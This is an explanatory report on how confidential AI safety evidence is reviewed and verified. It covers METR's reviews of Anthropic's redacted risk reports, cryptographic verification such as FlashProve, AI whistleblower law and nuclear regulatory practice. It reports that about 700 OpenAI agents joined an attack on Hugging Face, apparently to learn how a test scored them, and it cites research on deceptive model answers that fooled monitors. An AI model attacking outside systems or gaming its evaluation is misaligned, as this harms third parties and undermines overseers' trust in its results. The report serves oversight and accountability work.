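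Readers lose more from the redactions because the evidence was ambiguous. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it into one picture. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. If Anthropic had withheld one clear measurement, readers could have relied on METR's account almost as much as on the number itself. But readers can't tell whether another competent team would have settled on 1.3 or 3.

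METR's conclusion is more convincing because its team had not expected it. They thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on adding computing power. Thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. However, much of the evidence that changed the METR team's minds is missing from the public version.

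Outsiders also had estimates that Anthropic had published, of at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for one of its Haiku models. These too were the company's own figures, and the two may not measure quite the same thing. Thezvi thinks the scores of internal models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, which someone could argue from the released models alone. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and outsiders can't test them.

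Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat carried. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said METR had reached them completely independently. He argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said the company was still assessing the pros and cons.

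This is a better argument for secrecy than most companies can make about their safety documents. Publishing a method that doubles the pace of research would add to the danger METR was trying to measure if a rival copied it. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings with evaluators made a similar point to Reuters, saying that crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

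The argument applies better to the causes of the speed-up than to its size, but the redactions restricted what METR could say about both. A rival who learned that the pace had risen by, say, 2.3 times would not learn how to match it. The number might encourage the rival to hurry, but METR had already reported in its headline finding that the pace had roughly doubled. McCandlish also called the same information commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have redacted less if public safety had been the only consideration.

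McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis would be most useful if it included evidence missing from METR's public version. It could not replace an independent check, though, because Anthropic would still choose which evidence to release.

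### Public and private wordings of the same estimate

METR's second document of 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the report Anthropic published in August. METR read both the public and private versions, so its review is the most direct test of what a public version can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the wordings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

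| Public version | Private version |
|---|---|
| AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | The central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. It added: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

The public wording is defensible, since the estimate was just below two and Anthropic suspected that the true figure was lower still. But it leaves out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. News reports repeated the simpler version. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

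Brinsa adds that one of Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, which METR calculated from numbers in the private version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If the error in the 1.97 estimate were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. If Anthropic thought its estimate was probably 0.1 too high, the chance would still be 33%. The standard deviation is invented, but with any substantial uncertainty, a reader of the public version would have been too sure that the true speed-up was below two.

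KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR had read the private estimate and Anthropic's admission that it might already have passed two. METR had also spent weeks with other internal data that readers of the public report did not have.

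The exact figure may matter because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this risk. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true, since an early warning should come before the danger is high. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post quoted by thezvi, writing that, from her reading of the November assessment and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

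The August estimate and METR's November estimate are both close to two, but they are based on different comparisons. In August, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast it would go without AI. In November, METR compared the growth in the models' abilities with their growth in an earlier period, so its estimate also includes the effect of causes other than AI. If METR's guess about AI's share is right, Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace with AI and would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without it, so AI made progress about 1.7 times faster. METR's finding that the pace had doubled therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong to write "not yet by a factor of 2". The case that the public report was misleading depends mainly on what Anthropic wrote in the private one.

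Readers could not have discovered this from the public report because the more confident sentence, unlike a marked redaction, gave no sign that anything was missing. An evaluator with both versions can easily find this kind of difference, but it can tell readers only if it is allowed to publish its findings. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review, and it deserves some credit for letting METR describe the private estimate. Still, the public had only the more confident wording for almost three months.

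### The investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and METR published its report on 26 August 2026. The investigation was a different kind of test because it concerned an event rather than an argument. Hugging Face could check its own systems for traces of the break-in, but the investigators depended on OpenAI for the transcripts showing what OpenAI's agents had been thinking and telling one another.

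METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they had mainly wanted to understand how the test scored them, not to steal the answers. Incomplete transcripts would probably make the count too low, and they could skew the account of motives in any direction if the missing conversations were unlike the rest.

The investigators therefore needed the fuller set of transcripts that OpenAI supplied on the last of their three visits. Readers know about the gaps only because METR and Redwood disclosed them. Readers can't check whether the final set was complete, and the investigators couldn't check this with certainty either.

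OpenAI's control of the records limited what the public learned, and so did the investigators' worry about future access, which affected their wording and redactions. Stronger publication rights would not remove this worry, since a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluators next time. Because the investigators disclosed the worry, readers have reason to suspect that the report was milder than it might have been, but they cannot tell which parts were softened.

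The same summer's pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring gave readers even less to check, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public received only a short summary.

### How the reviews compare

The last column gives a rough judgment of whether someone with only public information could have reached the same conclusion.

| Review | What the evaluator saw | Conclusion | What the public did not see | Could a reader reach it? |
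|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, checklist answers and one interview | Risk is very low | Some technical details, and the checklist answers | Mostly for Opus 4, but not for Opus 4.1 |
| March 2026, sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Risk is very low but not negligible; several supporting claims are weak | Redacted parts of the report, and other private materials | Partly, with help from the model's public record |
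| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | The report and some unpublished evidence | Risk is very low, but the report does not adequately support this | Internal tests, monitoring and full survey results | Not from the report, but partly from METR's tests and the public record |
| November 2026, pace of research at Anthropic | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Progress is about twice as fast as before, with high uncertainty | A majority of the evidence METR found most informative | Only in part; the size and causes rest heavily on METR's judgment |
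| November 2026, Anthropic's August risk report | Public and private versions, and other internal data | Risk was low, but the public report understated the acceleration | The private estimate and Anthropic's doubts about it, until METR described them | No |
| August 2026, attack on Hugging Face | Transcripts, with a fuller set on the last visit | About 700 agents took part, mainly to understand the scoring | The full transcripts, and whatever the investigators left out | No, for the agents' motives |

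## Checking a claim without seeing the document

Readers of METR's reviews had to trust its account of evidence they couldn't see. Some technical methods reduce the need for trust by letting outsiders check facts about confidential material, such as that a document hasn't changed since a certain date or that a particular model wrote a particular reply. These methods can't establish that the document is true or that the model is safe.

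### Committing to a document

A cryptographic commitment is a published fingerprint of a document that the company keeps secret. The company makes the fingerprint with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string.

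A company could commit to the private version of a risk report like this:

1. It generates a long random number and adds it to the file.
2. It hashes the file and the number together.
3. It publishes the hash and the date somewhere it can't edit later, such as a regulator's register.
4. If a regulator or court asks for the report, the company hands over the file and the random number.
5. The regulator hashes them and compares the result with the published hash.

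If the two hashes match, the company had exactly this text by that date. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. Without it, a rival who knew that the file contained only the sentence "The monitor caught X of 100 attacks", but didn't know X, could hash the sentence with every number from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched.

Anthropic could have published a hash of its private August risk report alongside the public version. METR could then have confirmed in November that nobody had edited the passage about doubling the speed of research, though there is no sign that anyone did. A hash would also help in California, where companies must keep redacted text for five years, because the attorney general could check that the stored copy was the original.

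A company can use a hash to commit to a report that is false or leaves out a failed test. It could also commit to both an alarming version and a reassuring one, then reveal whichever suited it. A register that accepted only one hash for each report would prevent this. A law or contract has to require the company to reveal the report, because the hash doesn't.

### Revealing one section

A hash tree lets the company reveal one section of a report for checking, whereas a single hash requires it to hand over the whole report before anyone can check any of it. For a report with eight sections, the company hashes each section with a different random number. It then joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes, and repeats this to get two and then one. It publishes only the final hash, called the top hash.

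To reveal section 5, the company hands over the section, its random number and three other hashes. The reader hashes section 5 and then combines the result with each of the three in turn:

| Hash supplied by the company | What the reader can then calculate |
|---|---|
| Section 6 | The hash for sections 5 and 6 |
| Sections 7 and 8 combined | The hash for sections 5 to 8 |
| Sections 1 to 4 combined | The top hash |

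If the final result matches the published top hash, section 5 was part of the original report. Doubling the number of sections requires only one more hash, so a report with 1,024 sections would need ten.

A hash tree would work well with redaction. The company could publish seven sections in full and only the hash of the eighth. A regulator who later obtained the eighth could confirm that it was the text the company had withheld. But a reader who sees only one section can't tell whether another contradicts it. For example, section 5 might report that the monitor caught 95 of 100 attacks, while section 6 explains that the team had dropped the hardest ones.

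### Sampling confidential records

An auditor who can't read every confidential record can check a random sample. If a share f of the records is faulty, the chance that n random draws all miss the faulty ones is (1 − f)^n. With 5% faulty and 59 draws, this is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The total number of records barely matters, so 59 draws work about as well for ten million records as for ten thousand.

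Rare faults are much harder to find. If one record in 1,000 is faulty, 59 draws have only a 6% chance of including one, and the auditor would need about 3,000 draws to reach 95%. Sampling can therefore catch widespread carelessness but is likely to miss a single serious incident. The auditor also has to recognise the faults, and one who notices only half of the faulty records drawn would have a 78% chance of finding one in the original example.

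The calculation assumes that the auditor draws from the complete list. If the company removes the faulty records first, no number of draws will find them. A hash tree can help here too. If the company uses one to commit to its records every day, it can't delete or rewrite them once it knows which ones the auditor has chosen. It could still leave an incident out from the start, so the auditor needs another source to compare the records with, such as server logs.

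The auditor should also control how the sample is drawn. If 5% of records are faulty, a random sample of 59 will still contain no faulty records about one time in 20. A company that could secretly redraw the sample 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting at least one clean sample to show.

### Secure computing environments

A secure computing environment is a protected part of a chip that runs a program in isolation, so even the machine's owner can't normally read or change the data inside. The chip also signs a record of which program it ran.

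This could help with a problem described in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper on testing proprietary AI systems. A developer wants to protect its model, and an evaluator wants to keep its test questions from the developer. The paper argues that current and proposed practices give neither side enough privacy, and that researchers have particularly overlooked the evaluator's privacy.

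In a secure environment, the evaluator could supply 100 secret attacks and the developer could supply its secret monitor. A program would run the monitor on the attacks and release only the number caught. Both sides would have to inspect the program beforehand, since the chip's record identifies the program but doesn't show that its scoring makes sense. They would also have to agree on what it releases, because if it releases only the total, the evaluator won't learn what the missed attacks had in common.

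*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents Anthropic's research on using secure environments to protect model weights and users' data. The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the company that made the chip. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the chip's keys must stay secret, its built-in software must be secure, and the chip must resist indirect spying. Song adds that the method depends on particular graphics processors (GPUs) and doesn't extend to the TPU and Trainium chips that some developers use instead.

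### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result without revealing the data. For example, the company can prove that a model gave a particular reply to a question while keeping the model's weights secret. *NanoZK* (2026) contrasts this with methods that compute on encrypted data, which can hide a user's question but don't prove to an outside auditor that the advertised model answered it.

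The safety claim closest to being checkable in practice is that a company is serving the same model evaluators tested. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about AI verification, proving which version is running seems feasible with current methods and commercially useful. It could also reveal tampering by the developer's staff.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor. An evaluator could check the replies it received during testing against the commitment, and customers could later check their own replies against the same commitment.

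Researchers have quickly reduced the computing time these checks need. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) described zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than running a model normally. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Both figures are relative to reading the same text as a prompt, which takes less computation than generating it. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and the provider has to repeat it after roughly 16 million requests.

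A competing system called Sable makes different compromises. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes it and compares it with FlashProve.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | About 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| GPU time | 72 to 94 times ordinary prompt processing | 41 to 50 times its own serving software |
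| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No; about 20,000 proofs would reveal them |

Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, while FlashProve is closer to what a company with secret weights would need. However, Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve works only on mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token. FlashProve also doesn't hide the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR, and the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.

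The biggest practical problem is that FlashProve proves a calculation in whole numbers, while companies normally run their models with rounded decimals and often choose words partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token. This is unsurprising, since Solberg says the top choices of FlashProve's version and the original model differ at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match in full less than once in 1,000 times if the differences were independent.

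A company could avoid the mismatch by serving customers the whole-number version, but that version behaves slightly differently, so evaluators would have to test it. The company could instead use a looser check that tolerates some differences, but according to Ticong, such a check does not establish how the text was generated. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request, so a customer also needs to know how much of a reply the proof covers.

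Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress", according to Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026), and has not announced plans to use it in Claude. Its researchers wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol is secure, but the proofs do not cover the fast software that most people would use to check a reply. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the protocol and the code match.

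### Proving only a sample

A company can prove just a sample of its replies. If it proved one request in 10,000 at 72 times the normal cost, it would add less than 1% to its computing bill. *IMMACULATE* (2026) takes this approach and reports slowing a service by less than 1% while detecting cheaper models substituted for the advertised one. By the earlier calculation, 59 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching a company that used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies. At one proof per 10,000 requests, that would take about 590,000 requests. The company must commit to its replies before it learns which requests the auditor will choose.

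Researchers can also check a sample of the steps within a single calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the company commit to the steps in a hash tree and then reveal a few chosen at random. This cuts the company's work from minutes to milliseconds but gives less certainty.

Song applies sampling to the ordinary decimal calculation, which avoids the whole-number problem. But at the default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and cost more. The design is promising, but Song is an independent researcher working alone and has tested the full method mainly on small models, so it is not yet a working alternative.

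### Claims that no proof can settle

A proof about a model's weights may not cover the rest of the product. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* gives the example of Anthropic's Fable model, released in June 2026. According to its system card, Anthropic would silently make Fable's answers worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. A customer could confirm that Fable's weights had produced a reply without learning whether the classifier had affected it.

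A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a secret monitor caught 95 of 100 secret attacks, but not that the company tested for the right risks. Real attackers might try something different, or the company might have ignored a more serious danger. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which differences between reported attack success rates often came from how researchers measured success rather than how good the attacks were. It also cites other research in which models gave deceptive answers that fooled every monitor that judged them by their output.

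Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to weaken their claims when nobody outside can review the evidence, even in confidence. A company that kept its attacks secret from all outsiders could still report the score of 95, but could not use it to argue that the monitor was good enough for release. This seems right even if the company can prove the score mathematically, because the proof doesn't show whether the test was good.

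These methods also can't show whether staff follow a policy. If a policy requires two managers to read the risk report before a release, digital signatures can show that both managers' accounts gave approval, but not that either manager read the report. A signed attestation from each manager would make them answerable for the claim but wouldn't prove it. The staff interviews that Brundage and colleagues recommend would be better evidence, since an auditor could ask each manager what the report said about the five missed attacks.

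## What a confidentiality agreement cannot forbid

People who have read a confidential safety document may know that the public version is misleading, which no cryptographic proof can show. An NDA stops them from telling most people, but American law lets them tell certain officials and their own lawyers even if the agreement forbids it. European law goes further. Their protection depends on who they are, whom they tell and, usually, whether they suspect that someone has broken the law.

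### Four exceptions in American law

**Reports to the SEC.** Under Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, nobody may "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities violation. Enforcing an NDA, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The rule protects any individual, including an investor. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million to settle SEC charges that it had asked clients to sign agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact the SEC on their own initiative. The rule also binds companies that have never sold shares to the public. Its main limit is that it covers only possible securities violations, so it protects a report about a dangerous model only if someone may have misled investors about the model.

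The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, gives individuals immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in a court filing under seal. It doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the document. The act also doesn't mention claims for breach of contract, so a developer might still sue over the NDA. Courts often refuse to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, but the outcome is harder to predict for a lesser violation.

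Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting safety concerns, and may not punish them for doing so. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's safety rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal.

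This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on an older California law, which protects reports of suspected violations but not reports of dangers that break no law. Large developers must also give the covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

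**Subpoenas and court orders.** A private contract can't excuse anyone from giving evidence that a court, a grand jury or a congressional committee has the power to demand. Many NDAs allow this disclosure and require only advance notice, as OpenAI's terms for its audit report do. A judge may let the company produce the document under a protective order, which keeps it from the public. An informal request from a congressional aide or a journalist does not override an NDA.

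### One passage, three readers

Suppose a developer has told the public and its investors that its monitor caught 95 of 100 simulated attacks. Its private risk report contains this invented passage:

> Before the test, the team set aside 40 harder attacks. The monitor had caught eight of them.

The monitor therefore caught 103 of 140 attacks, or 74%. An analyst at an investment fund, a safety employee in California and an evaluator from an outside nonprofit all read the passage under confidentiality agreements. Each suspects the public claim was a half-truth that violated both the securities rules and SB 53.

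| Whom they might tell | Investor's analyst | Safety employee | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Their own lawyer, to report a suspected violation | Yes, though the contract claim is less certain | Yes | Yes, though the contract claim is less certain |
| California attorney general | Has trade-secret immunity; the contract claim is uncertain | Yes, with protection from retaliation | Has trade-secret immunity; the contract claim is uncertain |
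| The developer's managers | Usually | Yes, with protection from retaliation | Usually |
| A court or committee with a valid subpoena | Must answer, subject to any objection | Must answer, subject to any objection | Must answer, subject to any objection |
| The press, customers or another researcher | No | No | Only what the contract allows |

The rules protect the analyst and the evaluator as individuals. They may not protect the fund or the nonprofit if it sends the passage to the attorney general in its own name, because the trade-secret immunity refers to individuals. Of the three people, only the safety employee has job protection under SB 53. A developer that disliked a report to the authorities could leave the fund out of its next share sale or decline to renew the evaluator's contract, and no American law clearly forbids either.

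Embedded evaluators such as METR's staff at Anthropic probably don't count as employees for this purpose. They have company laptops and office space, but METR employs them.

If the developer had never published the figure of 95 or given it to investors, the passage would still show that the monitor misses four-fifths of the harder attacks, but there might be no legal violation to report. The SEC rule and the trade-secret immunity would then be of little use to the analyst and the evaluator. The safety employee could still go to the attorney general if the weakness created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An evaluator who wants to warn someone about a danger that breaks no law depends almost entirely on the publication rights in the contract.

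### The 2024 letter and the complaint to the SEC

AI researchers raised this problem publicly in 2024. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who questioned the Bing tests, left OpenAI, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says the law had offered him little protection.

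In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that their NDAs were broad enough to silence them. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open discussion. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

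The last request is the hardest for a company to grant. An employee may misjudge what is dangerous to publish, and a company that fears leaks may show the evidence to fewer staff. But an employee whose warning is ignored has no other way to reach the people at risk.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any government reward for whistleblowing. If the allegations were accurate, these terms probably violated SEC Rule 21F-17. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the ban on criticizing the company from its departure process.

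Company policies have improved since then. OpenAI released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar promises. In its October 2024 safety framework, it committed not to use them to stop people raising safety concerns publicly. Former employees can now say more freely that a monitor is inadequate, but they usually still can't publish confidential details such as the 40 missing attacks.

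### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

The question of where criticism becomes disclosure arose again in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated *Wall Street Journal* report, gives the fullest account. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected that the source was Ryan Greenblatt,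 the AI safety researcher who had helped METR examine the transcripts. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement saying the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct with several violations but did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

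The link to METR comes partly from the first press reports, whose unnamed sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. It also comes from Korbak, who says OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job".

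All three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company or being the source for the article on Astra. Greenblatt also denies leaking to The Information. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and removed company secrets before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she promptly reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

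Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the researchers mishandled, or how. It may have legal reasons for not saying, and describing a leaked design could reveal more of it. The researchers can't prove that they never disclosed a secret. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, but using them also removed evidence that might have supported either side.

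Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. If he worked in California, SB 53 might protect that conversation as an internal warning about catastrophic risk. But METR and Redwood are not government bodies, and no American whistleblower law clearly protects an employee who gives them confidential information. The researchers would therefore be in a much stronger legal position if they could show that OpenAI fired them for their internal warnings.

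SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove because the employee has to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Retaliation may be much harder to prove in places without such a rule. Sayidali and colleagues point to another OpenAI safety executive, whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

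In a letter published on 8 October, Korbak, Balesni and Wang urged OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with outside evaluators. They also asked it to state clearly how employees may work with such groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and in November it announced the agreements with METR, Apollo and two others. At least one of the new rules, the limit on Apollo's conversations with staff, is clear but restrictive.

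### The federal bill

The U.S. Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and the Senate sent it to its health and labour committee. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

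The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies nationwide when they report violations of federal law, security failures that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The last category would cover many of the lawful dangers raised in the 2024 letter. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Prompting Congress to Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill would also restrict NDAs that prevent reports to federal authorities. It offers no reward for reporting.

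Of the three readers of the invented passage, the bill would mainly help the employee. It would also cover an evaluator who contracts directly with the developer, but it is less clear whether it would cover one employed by METR or Apollo. It would not protect the investor's analyst. The bill focuses on reports to the government, so it would probably not protect an OpenAI researcher who took a concern to METR.

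If the bill does not become law before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The bill has a reasonable chance of returning because three of its original sponsors are Democrats, but the new majority has not said whether it will be a priority.

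### Protection in the European Union

The EU protects people who report breaches of its AI Act. Article 87 of the act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to these reports, and the full protection took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office opened a secure channel for anonymous tips in November 2025.

The directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, self-employed workers, shareholders, and people working for contractors and suppliers, if they learned of the breach through their work. An outside evaluator would therefore usually qualify. It is less clear whether an investor's analyst would, because the directive covers shareholders but was written mainly for people who depend on the organisation economically. No contract can waive these rights. Someone who reasonably believes a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking an NDA to make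 it.

It also allows some disclosures to the public, which comes closest to what the 2024 letter asked for. A person can usually go to the press if the authorities have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go at once if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or that the authorities are likely to retaliate or conceal the evidence.

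As under most American law, though, the report must concern an actual or likely breach of the rules or an attempt to defeat their purpose, so a danger that the AI Act doesn't address is not enough.

The directive's reach outside Europe is uncertain too. It works through the national laws of EU countries, while most frontier developers employ their safety staff in the United States or Britain. The American trade-secret immunity covers disclosures only to American officials, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators. If a researcher in San Francisco were fired for sending the AI Office the passage about the 40 attacks, a California court might disregard the European protection.

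## Restricted safety disclosure in other industries

In some older industries, outsiders can routinely examine confidential safety evidence, without depending on a whistleblower to find a problem and take a personal risk to report it. Elsewhere, people relied for years on safety claims that nobody independent had checked.

### Nuclear power

A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor in the United States must first convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the design is safe. Its application may include test data and computer methods that a supplier spent years developing. The company can ask the NRC to withhold these from the public under regulation 10 CFR 2.390.

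*Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, in the government's online collection of regulations (eCFR), sets out the full procedure. The company marks every page that contains a secret and gives the legal basis for withholding it. A senior manager signs an affidavit that identifies the passages and describes the specific harm that publication would cause. The NRC may publish anything the company did not mark.

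The NRC then checks the claim, including whether the information is already available elsewhere. Even if the claim is sound, the NRC must weigh the company's competitive position against the public's right to know the basis for a decision, so it can still publish a trade secret. If it rejects a request, it gives its reasons and sets a date for publication. Hattingh's two proposals for American AI laws would introduce similar safeguards.

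Companies normally file a second version for the public, with the confidential details blanked out. CustomsMobile's *Proprietary information* reproduces a related NRC rule for environmental filings, which calls for a public summary of the material a company wants withheld. A public reactor report might state that in a simulated accident the metal tubes around the fuel reached [blank] degrees, below the legal limit of 1,204°C. The reader learns the limit and the company's conclusion, but not how close the temperature came to the limit. People who formally challenge a licence may be able to see the missing number under a protective order.

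### Papers the staff can read but not keep

NRC staff also read supporting papers that the company never submits, such as detailed calculations. *Regulatory Audits* (2019), an internal NRC instruction, describes the procedure. Staff send the company a plan, normally at least 14 days ahead, and publish it with any confidential information removed. They then read the papers at the plant, at a supplier's office or through an online portal, which the company is supposed to set up so that staff can't download or copy anything. Staff may take a document away only with the company's permission and for a good reason, such as resolving a safety problem faster.

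These limits protect the company's secrets and keep the documents out of government records. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the public can request any document in an NRC employee's possession, even if the company never formally submitted it, but not one the employee only read on the company's screen.

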